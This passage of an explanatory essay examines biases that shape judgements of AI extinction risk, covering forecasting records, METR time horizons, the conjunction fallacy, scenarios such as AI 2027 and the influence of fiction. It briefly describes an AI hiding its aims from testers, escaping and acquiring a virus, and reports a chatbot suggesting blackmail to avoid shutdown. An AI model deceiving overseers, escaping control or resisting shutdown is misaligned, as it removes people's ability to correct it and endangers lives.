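The other students learned that cases doubled every three days, which is the same rate of growth. Their median guess was 256,000, and 67% guessed too low. Starting from 1,000 cases, that guess amounts to eight doublings instead of the correct ten. Giving students the doubling time therefore greatly reduced the error but did not remove it. When growth was slower, at 9% a day, the right answer was about 13,000. The median guess was 5,000 among students who saw the daily rate and 15,000 among those who saw the doubling time. Most students in both groups expected the others to guess too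 low, yet they made the same mistake themselves. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* concludes that knowing about the bias does not prevent it.

The bias also affects memory of recent events. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked Americans how many Covid-19 cases there had been on each of the previous five days. The average answers rose in nearly a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, understating the growth by 45.7%. In another of their studies, all participants knew that cases were doubling every three days, but those who worked out the number one doubling at a time gave final estimates 173% higher than those who jumped straight to the fifteenth day. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential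 growth*, people badly underestimated an epidemic graphed on an ordinary scale, but were nearly right when the scale was logarithmic, with equal steps representing equal multiples.

Outside the laboratory, Stango and Zinman found that households with more exponential-growth bias borrowed more and saved less, even after allowing for many other differences. *Exponential‐Growth Bias And Lifecycle Consumption* classed about a third of a representative sample of Americans as fully biased. Levy and Tasoff (2017) report in *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence* that people also overrate their own answers to questions about exponential growth, so they see little reason to ask for help.

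None of these studies included questions about AI. They show that the error is common and large when people guess quickly, but professional forecasters can use a calculator and look up past trends.

### The record of AI forecasts

The table lists some forecasts of AI progress that have come due, and shows which way people erred. MATH, like FrontierMath, tests mathematics. MMLU tests general knowledge, SWE-bench Verified tests programming, and Cybench tests hacking.

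| Who made the forecast | What they were predicting | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2021 | Best MATH score by June 2022 | 13% | 50% |
| Superforecasters, 2021 | Best MMLU score by June 2022 | 57% | 68% |
| 421 survey respondents, about the start of 2025 | FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| The same respondents | SWE-bench Verified score at the end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
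| The same respondents | Cybench score at the end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| The same respondents | Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies at the end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Year in which AI solves a major open mathematics problem | 2054 | 2026 |
| Benjamin Todd, August 2025 | FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |

The blog Planned Obsolescence describes the contest that produced the 2021 forecasts. Superforecasters considered a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely, and the professor who ran the contest had expected even slower progress. A year later the professor made new forecasts for both benchmarks, which were close to the actual results.

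The XPT took place after those surprises, but its participants still underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes were known by 2025. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. The biggest surprise was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

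One such result would prove little, since events with a 10% probability should happen one time in ten. Four in the same direction are better evidence of a bias, although they were not independent, because the same improvements in language models contributed to all of them. But the forecasters overestimated progress in green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Across all the questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend.

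People who followed AI closely did better over a single year. Epoch AI reviewed the forecasts of 421 people for 2025, most of whom had some professional or academic experience in AI. Half of them expected machines that could outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts were close on most benchmarks, but too low for hacking and slightly too high for programming. They badly underestimated revenue, which grew by a factor of 4.8. Many had assumed it would double or triple in a year, so they chose too low a growth rate rather than misunderstanding how growth compounds. They also overestimated how many Americans would call technology the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when the figure was about 0.6%.

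Todd (2026), a writer on AI, published the most recent scoring, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which covers 18 months of forecasts up to October 2026. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Advances the leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months. Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, but it reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, but it was already $100 billion in July.

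Todd's own forecasts were also too low, largely for two reasons. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one in case the faster pace did not last, which was a reasonable way to deal with uncertainty. Todd had also not fully appreciated that, on an exponential curve, a rise from 2% to 4% represents the same progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. This is very close to the mistake that the Swiss students made. However, treating each doubling as equal progress works only for low scores, because a score above 50% cannot double.

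Some forecasts of AI progress were accurate or too fast. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario, *AI 2027*, which described a rapid rise to superintelligence. They found that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, then raised that figure to about 75% in July 2026. At 75%, something they expected to take 12 months takes 16. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and their timing was "just right" overall, according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*. They expected language skills too late and progress in games and robotics too early, and those errors partly cancelled out.

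Forecasters on both sides are also too sure of themselves. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, asked readers for ranges they were 90% sure would contain various measures of AI in 2027 and 2030. On one question, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could turn out right. The other questions showed the same overconfidence.

### Curves that bend

Someone who has learned not to underestimate exponential growth can make the opposite mistake and expect it to continue when it is about to slow. Growth that depends on limited resources often follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is steepest in the middle and then levels off. Early on, a sigmoid is very hard to tell from an exponential.

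The main dispute of this kind concerns the time horizon, METR's measure of AI progress. It is how long a skilled person needs for the software tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. METR (2026) describes the original finding that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives doubling times on METR's newer set of tasks of 196 days for 2019–2025 and 131 days since 2023. Over three years, doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 35, while doubling every 131 days multiplies it by about 330. *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at tenfold a year, which would mean 1,000-fold in three years, but forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

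Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data fit a sigmoid at least as well as an exponential. Using METR's estimates for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, they found that the curve had already passed its steepest point, on 6 June 2025. They suggested that the basic ability of language models began to level off in late 2024, and that growth continued only because developers had started training models to reason step by step. On this account, reasoning would also begin to level off around June 2026, and overall progress would then flatten without another breakthrough.

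Ge and colleagues wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth were fragile, and did not claim to have shown that AI was slowing down. They acknowledged that they had tested their curves only on the data used to fit them. Their measure of error also favoured the sigmoid because it counted errors in units of time. An hour's error in a recent model's horizon therefore counted far more than a tenfold error for an early model that managed tasks of a few seconds. METR had fitted its curve using proportional errors, which give old and new models equal weight.

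Later data count heavily against the simple sigmoid, which levels off at twice its height at the steepest point. METR estimated horizons of 1.5 to 2.25 hours for the best models released around June 2025, so a curve steepest at that point should level off at 3 to 4.5 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released days after the last model in the data, had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, though with a wide margin of error. By April 2026, AI could complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time. The tasks it could complete half the time must have been longer still, because success rates fall as tasks get longer.

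The two-part version has not faced the same test, because its forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and METR's chart ended in May with Claude Mythos, another Anthropic model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and did not dispute the exponential growth up to then. But a fit to past data can't show when a curve will bend, and some people have read the same data as showing faster-than-exponential growth. In the discussion of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* (about 840,000 years), one contributor thought it plausible that the horizon would become infinite at a definite date, but called the trend noisy.

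Even a reliable curve doesn't show how much more capable an AI has become. Nguyen and Fithian compared the time people need for 228 tasks with how hard 26 AIs found them. Tasks that take a person two minutes were nearly as hard for the AIs as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though each is a tenfold increase. The upper end of the scale is also less certain, because METR timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

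A large multiple can make progress sound greater than it is. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), which warns that people fail to grasp exponential growth, extends METR's original trend to project AI "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030". GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes. Five thousand times that is 333 hours, or roughly eight weeks of full-time work. An AI that could complete two-month programming tasks alone half the time would be extremely useful and perhaps dangerous, but few people would describe it as 5,000 times more capable. The paper leaves open whether the trend applies to work outside the tests.

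### Dangers that seem far away

People also tend to give less weight to events that are further in the future, which economists call discounting. At a rate of 3% a year, a harm in 2100 counts about 11% as much as the same harm today. Discounting concerns how much an event matters, not how probable it is, so someone can think extinction by 2100 quite likely and still care little about it. Economists who study retirement savings similarly treat impatience as a preference, even when people later regret it, and exponential growth bias as a mistake of perception.

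Discounting can make a mistake about pace more serious. AI researchers gave a date of 2047 when asked about "tasks" and 2116 when asked about "occupations". At a discount rate of 3% a year, a harm in 2047 counts for about 54% as much as the same harm today, and a harm in 2116 counts for about 7%. A person who expects advanced AI in the next century may therefore put the subject aside before considering how dangerous it would be. Discounting biases estimates of risk when people treat "this is a long way off" as if it meant "this is improbable".

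According to the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's construal-level theory, people think about distant events in general terms and near ones in detail. Someone moving house next year may think of a fresh start, but a week before the move they may think of boxes and a van. An extinction predicted for 2100 is likewise easy to discuss in the abstract. It is unclear whether this makes extinction seem more or less likely, because a vague picture leaves out both the ways it could happen and the obstacles to it.

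Distant forecasts are also harder to learn from. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, point out that forecasters of existential risk get slow feedback on their accuracy and have few good short-term indicators of long-term outcomes. Most evidence of forecasting skill comes from forecasts of events months away. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. The end of 2100 is about 27,000 days away, 90 times as far as the 300-day forecasts.

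People may find it easier to hold on to their initial view when they get no feedback. In the XPT, those most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. The tournament's organisers saw this as a sign that people look for confirming evidence when they won't soon be proved wrong. The pattern could also reflect a sensible belief that the danger will come from systems much more powerful than today's, which would take time to build. Sceptics who give a very low figure for 2100 are just as unlikely to be embarrassed by the result.

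### From the pace of AI to the risk of extinction

Someone who underestimates the pace of AI may underestimate the risk of extinction only slightly. One way to estimate the chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone by 2100 is to multiply two probabilities: that someone builds it by then, and that it kills everyone if they do. A person who gives 50% for the first and 2% for the second gets 1% overall. If recent progress convinces them that superintelligence is certain to arrive by 2100, their total rises only to 2%. For someone who had given its arrival only a 5% chance, the total could rise twentyfold.

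Pace can also affect how dangerous the technology would be. Rapid progress leaves researchers less time to find ways of controlling AI and governments less time to agree on rules. But someone who has underestimated AI's progress may also have underestimated how quickly it could help with defence. The forecasting record does not show which effect is larger, because the benchmark scores and revenue figures measure only what AI can do and how much people pay for it.

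The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between XPT participants' accuracy on the 38 short-range questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100, and none was statistically significant. Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate overall, and the more accurate individuals did not consistently favour either group's view. The experts did better on AI benchmarks and were more worried about extinction, but these results do not show that better judgement leads to greater worry.

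This result doesn't show that accuracy is irrelevant. The questions also covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons and green energy, so a good score did not necessarily mean that someone understood AI. The groups' scores differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, too little to explain much of the gap between their views of the risk. Epoch's results are also inconclusive. Three quarters of its respondents gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to outdo people at every task would lead to something as bad as extinction, and as a group they predicted most benchmarks well. But those who expected such machines by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected them later, and Epoch did not report whether the worried respondents forecast better than the unworried ones.

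More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% probability and experts gave it 9%. The results will show for the first time whether people whose eight-year forecasts were accurate hold different views about extinction from those whose forecasts were not.

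## How stories and vivid detail change what seems likely

Most people first meet the idea of extinction from AI in a story, such as a film, a news report or an imagined history of the next few years. Adding details makes a story more convincing but less probable, because each detail is one more thing that has to happen.

### Why detail convinces people

In 1983, Tversky and Kahneman described a fictional woman called Linda to 142 students. Linda was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy, and had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked the students which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement cannot be more probable, yet 85% of the students chose it. They seem to have judged by resemblance, since Linda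 sounds like a feminist but not like a bank teller.

Some students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist, which would make their answer reasonable. To test this, Tversky and Kahneman changed the first statement for another group to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". Even then, 57% rated the more detailed statement as more probable.

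The conjunction fallacy is less common when people are paid for the right answer and can discuss the question. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, repeated the original experiment in California, and 50 of 86 students (58%) made the mistake. The rate fell to 33% among students who stood to win $4 for the right answer, and to 10% among those who could also talk it over with two others. Charness and colleagues concluded that economists need not worry much about the fallacy. Their results are less reassuring for judgements about extinction, because nobody can pay people for getting those right.

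In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman also asked 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts, to make forecasts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations that year. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

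These estimates conflict, and the lower one may be the mistake. Analysts in the first group may not have thought of an invasion of Poland, and so may have missed one of the most likely causes of a break. In that case, the detail gave the second group useful information. Either way, the analysts' answers depended heavily on whether someone had suggested a cause to them.

Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Students thought a convicted smuggler was slightly more likely to have killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police" than to have killed an employee for any reason at all. A story in which an AI kills people to stop them from switching it off may also seem more credible because the motive explains the killing.

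### Underestimating events with many causes

People tend to make the opposite mistake about events that can happen in any of several ways. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, describe an experiment in which people chose between bets on drawing marbles from a bag:

- One bet paid out if a single marble from a bag that was half red turned out to be red. The chance of winning was 50%.
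- Another required seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red, with each marble going back into the bag before the next draw. The chance was 0.9⁷, or 48%.
- A third required at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red. The chance was 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%.

Most people preferred the 48% bet to the 50% bet, and the 50% bet to the 52% bet, so they chose the worse bet both times. The experiment did not compare the 48% and 52% bets directly, but the two results suggest that people would choose the 48% bet.

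Anchoring could explain both mistakes. Someone considering seven red marbles in a row starts from the 90% chance of each draw and does not come down far enough. For the third bet, the person starts from 10% and does not go up far enough. *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973) reports the same pattern, in which people's estimates for a combined event stay too close to the probability of its parts.

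Tversky and Kahneman expected this to make people too optimistic about plans and safety. A new product succeeds only if every stage of its development goes well, so planners will tend to overestimate its chances. A nuclear reactor can fail if any essential component fails, so people will tend to underestimate the danger when each one is very reliable.

### Both mistakes in one story

A single story about AI can lead to both mistakes. Suppose a developer trains an AI that hides its aims, the testers do not notice, and the developer releases it. The AI copies itself to other computers, persuades a laboratory to help it, and obtains a virus, which kills everyone. If each of these seven steps has a 60% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a probability of 0.6⁷, or about 3%. A listener who starts from 60% and adjusts too little might say 20%.

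Now suppose there are 20 independent routes to extinction, each as likely as this one. The chance that at least one happens is 43%. If the listener also gives 20% as the total risk of extinction, that figure is about seven times too high for the story and less than half the correct total.

These numbers are invented, and the total depends on how much the routes have in common. If all 20 shared the first six steps and differed only in the last, the total would be below 5%, and the listener's 20% would be too high for the total as well as for a single route. People who say that AI could kill everyone in countless ways therefore need to show that those ways are separate. If they all require an AI that hides its aims and escapes control, a long list of weapons adds little to the risk.

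Andrew Critch's listeners, who stopped worrying once they could prevent the disaster in one story, treated one route to disaster as the only one. Someone who judges the danger by how gripping a story is makes the conjunction error. People on either side of the debate can make either mistake. The prediction that testers will notice, the company will withdraw the system and its rivals will do the same is also a chain of events, and people may overrate its likelihood. They may also underrate the combined protection of several independent safeguards, any one of which would be enough.

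People who warn about AI are in a difficult position when listeners such as Gary Marcus reasonably ask how it could kill literally everyone. A specific answer may make one route seem more likely than it is and invites the reply that this route could be blocked, while a general answer sounds evasive. Multiplying the probabilities of a route's steps corrects the overestimate but doesn't account for routes that nobody has listed.

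### What a detailed scenario is for

The best-known detailed scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, often month by month, and has two endings. In one, AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and the AI remains under human control.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues compared writing their scenario to US military war games about Taiwan. They said writing out the whole story made them notice questions and connections they would otherwise have missed. They also wanted to make specific predictions so that critics could disagree in public and everyone could later see who had been right. They described the scenario as a forecast, not a recommendation, and invited people to write competing ones.

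They also explained that the scenario shows roughly what they considered the single most likely course, so its events happen somewhat earlier than their median forecast. A long scenario can be its writers' best guess and still have almost no chance of coming true as written, but readers can easily mistake the most likely course for a likely one. If a coin lands on heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 20 tosses is all heads, but its probability is only about 1 in 27,000.

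A scenario should therefore be judged by its separate predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo could measure how far AI progress had fallen behind their scenario only because its predictions were specific. But accurate predictions about the early part would not confirm either ending. Tversky and Kahneman similarly thought that scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible, but could be highly misleading as the main way to estimate its probability.

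*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested whether a vivid scenario changes experts' minds. The study surveyed 111 people with experience in AI, most of them academic researchers. Each rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading one of four texts. The vivid text came from *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Two others were an excerpt from Stuart Russell on the difficulty of controlling AI and an older essay by Bill Joy about dangerous technologies. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article that did not mention extinction.

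Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the vivid scenario had no clear advantage over the magazine article. Readers found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. One reader complained that one of the texts offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Only 87 people got past the reading stage, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It is also weak evidence about the public, since many of these experts already had firm opinions.

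### Treating fiction as evidence

Writers choose events that make a good plot, but as LessWrong's *Good-Story Bias* points out, nature does not select events this way. People who carry the writers' preference into forecasts show what Bostrom calls "good-story bias". A plot about the end of the world usually needs a struggle and people who might win it. In the *Terminator* films, an AI called Skynet starts a nuclear war, and the survivors fight its robots for years. The films would not have had this plot if Skynet had killed everyone in one afternoon.

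It is hard to predict how the bias affects estimates of extinction. Films make a war between people and machines easy to imagine, which could raise the perceived danger of AI. But some people almost always survive in these films, which could make extinction seem less likely than a long war. Someone who knew about AI only from films might therefore expect it to turn on humanity and lose.

In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that when he tried to discuss advanced AI, people immediately brought up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. He called this "generalization from fictional evidence". People know that the films are invented, but still treat them as past cases to learn from. A forecaster can give an event a 10% chance, whereas a scriptwriter has to decide whether it happens. The film also determines where the discussion starts. People begin by arguing about whether robots will rebel, and even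 those who think they won't may not ask whether rebellion is the right thing to worry about.

The same objection applies to people who dismiss a danger because it sounds like science fiction. Appearing in a film doesn't make an event less likely to happen. When Field asked experts for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one named the idea that AI would become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". That is a fair criticism of someone who got the idea from films, but it is not a reason to reject an argument for the danger that relies on neither consciousness nor films.

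Many experts believe that films have distorted the public's view of AI, but the evidence for this is mostly opinion. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* reports interviews in which participants said that popular culture had polarised views of AI and distracted people from what the technology could currently do. One participant made a similar complaint about books by Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark, saying that their "wonderful stories" make certain dangers easy to talk about without showing that these are the greatest ones. The interviews did not measure how audiences were affected. Roy-Stang and Davies's prediction about films of killer robots is also untested.

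There is better evidence that drama affects which stories people see. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes a video by Drew Spartz about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did badly at first. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a reference to a detail deep in Anthropic's research paper, and it reached 10 million views. Spartz has since moved from industry news to stories about how AI could take over, and says such stories evoke "the most primal caveman emotion".

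Views measure attention, and many of those 10 million people may have been just as sceptical afterwards. The article also reports that research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that existential risk ranks lowest among the public's concerns about AI, below job losses and harm to relationships. The first *Terminator* film came out in 1984. If such films strongly affect what people worry about, four decades of them have still not made extinction the public's main concern about AI.

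### What changed at one public talk

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* measured people's opinions before and after they heard the case for AI extinction risk in person. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes in March 2026. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the idea that training on human writing might make AI easier to align. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

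About 180 people came to the event. Before and after it, they could use their phones to choose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares, who wrote up the results, could match the before and after answers of 89 people. Of these, 29 moved to a higher range, six moved to a lower one and 54 did not change. The median answer moved up by one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%, so the apparent rise of 20 percentage points reflects the width of the ranges. The mean, which Kestin and Soares calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

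| How much people had heard about the subject before | Number | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One other person had heard nothing about the subject before. The less people knew about it, the more their estimates tended to rise. Newcomers may have had the most to learn or been the easiest to sway, and the survey cannot separate these explanations. The fall in experts' estimates is based on only two people.

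The audience also limits what the results can show. People who spend an evening on a book with this title are likely to be unusually interested in its argument and perhaps unusually open to it. Their average estimate before the talk was 50.5%, compared with about 16% among AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because the talk had not convinced them, the results exaggerate its effect.

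A more serious weakness is that there was no control group. Some people might have raised their estimates just because they had spent an hour thinking about the subject, or to give the answer the speaker seemed to want. Anonymous answers reduce this pressure but do not remove it. To separate the effect of the argument, the organisers could have assigned people at random to this talk or to one on another subject. To find out whether the storytelling mattered, they would also have needed a third talk with the same argument in less vivid language.

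People's average confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a scale from 1 to 5, with the largest increase among those who had known only a little. Kestin and Soares interpreted this as greater clarity. It could also be what Tversky and Kahneman called the "illusion of validity", in which people feel sure of a prediction because it fits what they have heard, even when that information is scanty or unreliable. An hour of coherent argument could produce this feeling even if the argument was wrong.

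### Whether Skynet uses up people's worry

If frightening stories do persuade people, they might also draw attention away from other dangers. Agar and Vilaça (2025) argue in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* that Skynet attracts more worry than it deserves, while climate change attracts too little. They explain this using the sociologist Max Weber's idea of charisma, which he applied to leaders whose followers treat them as having extraordinary powers. They suggest that threats can have charisma too, as some endangered animals do. People care a great deal about the Siberian tiger and very little about the sandy blind mole-rat, which is also endangered.

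Agar and Vilaça's argument depends on the psychologist Elke Weber's idea of a "finite pool of worry", in which more concern about one problem leaves less for others. They also distinguish two kinds of reason for worrying more. New evidence, such as a worse climate forecast, is an intrinsic reason. A film with good actors is an extrinsic one, since it can raise concern without adding evidence. They think that ChatGPT gave people an intrinsic reason to worry somewhat more about superintelligence, but that part of the increase in worry came from stories.

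The distinction is useful, but it cannot show that people worry too much about superintelligence. That would require an estimate of how dangerous superintelligence is, and Agar and Vilaça say they offer none. An extrinsic influence can bring concern closer to the right level or push it further away. The tiger's looks attract concern, for example, but the tiger is also endangered. Agar and Vilaça welcome the possibility of a film that would make people worry more about climate change, because they think people currently worry too little about it.

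Agar and Vilaça also point out that a language model is very unlikely to find America's nuclear launch codes in its training data, since nobody would have posted them on Reddit or Wikipedia. This is a good objection to the plot of *Terminator 2* but a weak reason to worry less about AI in general. Like the response of Critch's listeners, it addresses only one route to catastrophe. Agar and Vilaça's proposed remedy is more helpful. They want people from more varied backgrounds to imagine the future, so that society also hears about dangers Hollywood has ignored.

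Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a common criticism that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and job losses. In three experiments in 2024, 10,800 people in the US and UK either saw no headlines or read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

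The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, people also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points. The third experiment found a smaller increase, which was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. If people had a fixed amount of worry to divide among risks, concern about immediate harms should have fallen.

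In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter less if they occurred, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction, and it did not appear in the third and largest experiment, where people in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi therefore found no consistent evidence of distraction.

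Their result is more credible because it was not obviously the one they hoped for. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes Hoes's announcement of the study, which calls existential risk "sci-fi doom", and notes that any bias probably ran against this finding. The essay argues that worries about AI usually add to one another, so people should be sceptical of claims that one displaces another.

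However, five headlines influence people much less than a film or years of news coverage. The main comparison was also between different harms from AI, so it doesn't show whether fear of an AI like Skynet makes people worry less about climate change. And people can worry about two problems at once more easily than a parliament can debate two bills at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this last point and notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

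### Catastrophe stories and metaphors in policy

Warnings about extinction reached governments in 2023. In an open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The Center for AI Safety then published a statement, signed by many leading researchers, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) report in *AI going rogue?* that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated this warning to the European Parliament that September. According to *Big bang, low bar*, the White House and Downing Street also discussed the question before the British government held its AI Safety Summit in November.

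Bareis and colleagues also point to SB 1047, a California bill that the Center for AI Safety helped draft. It would have required safety tests for the most advanced models and made large companies liable for certain catastrophic harms. Critics said that such bills steered the debate towards speculative dangers. The story was strong enough to shape the bill, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

These events show that politicians used the language of extinction, but not that the language changed what they did. The release of ChatGPT alarmed many people at about the same time and could explain both the warnings and the response. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes a similar objection to the claim that talk of extinction caused the boom in AI investment. It suggests that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and that faster development then made people more worried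 about extinction.

Bareis and colleagues overstate the case when they say that Vice President JD Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped make existential risk central to US policy. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes political groups, some funded by technology figures allied with President Trump, that attack people who warn of extinction as "doomers" and accuse them of holding back American progress. Stories about catastrophe can evidently provoke opposition as well as agreement. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said that they must not distract policymakers, although it did not rule out catastrophe.

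Metaphors influence judgement less obviously than whole stories do. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and found that many presented people and machines as rivals in a contest. They see the same idea in the name of a difficult test for AI models, *Humanity's Last Exam*, which was earlier called *Humanity's Last Stand*. They read the name as implying that humanity loses something when a model passes. They studied how researchers write and did not measure how readers or legislators respond.

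Field's survey comes closer to measuring the connection between metaphors and policy. It found that AI experts fell into two groups. One group thought of AI as a tool, and tended to agree that it would have no goals of its own and that people could always switch it off. The other thought of it as an agent, more like a species than a piece of software, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. Agreement that people could always switch AI off averaged 3.4 out of 5 among experts who wanted developers to build human-level AI soon, and 1.8 among those who wanted nobody ever to build it.

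The metaphor may have shaped these policy preferences, or people may have chosen the metaphor that suited conclusions they had already reached. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by describing the same system to some legislators as a tool and to others as a new species, then asking both groups which rules they would support.

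## How scale, feeling and a sense of control affect the judgement

Stories affect which dangers people think about. The number of lives at stake should partly determine how much people care about a danger, but it often has little effect. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity. People also judge how likely a danger is partly by how it makes them feel and by whether anyone seems to control it.

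### Concern that barely grows with the numbers

In the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked shoppers at two malls how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. Some shoppers read that the money would save 2,000 birds a year, others 20,000 or 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively. Daniel Kahneman and others suggested that people picture a single exhausted bird covered in oil, however many birds there are, and offer an amount that matches how the picture makes them feel.

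The questionnaire may have contributed to this result, because it also described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%" of the population, so shoppers who cared mainly about the species had little reason to pay more for the larger number. The economist Richard Carson, who defends such surveys, accepted in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* that a survey can produce answers like these, but denied that they are typical. Companies had a financial interest in the dispute, because such surveys can help decide what a polluter owes after a spill. Carson noted that several critics of the method, including Desvousges and Kahneman, had testified on behalf of oil and chemical companies. Their testimony is a reason not to rely on the bird study alone, though it doesn't make the study wrong.

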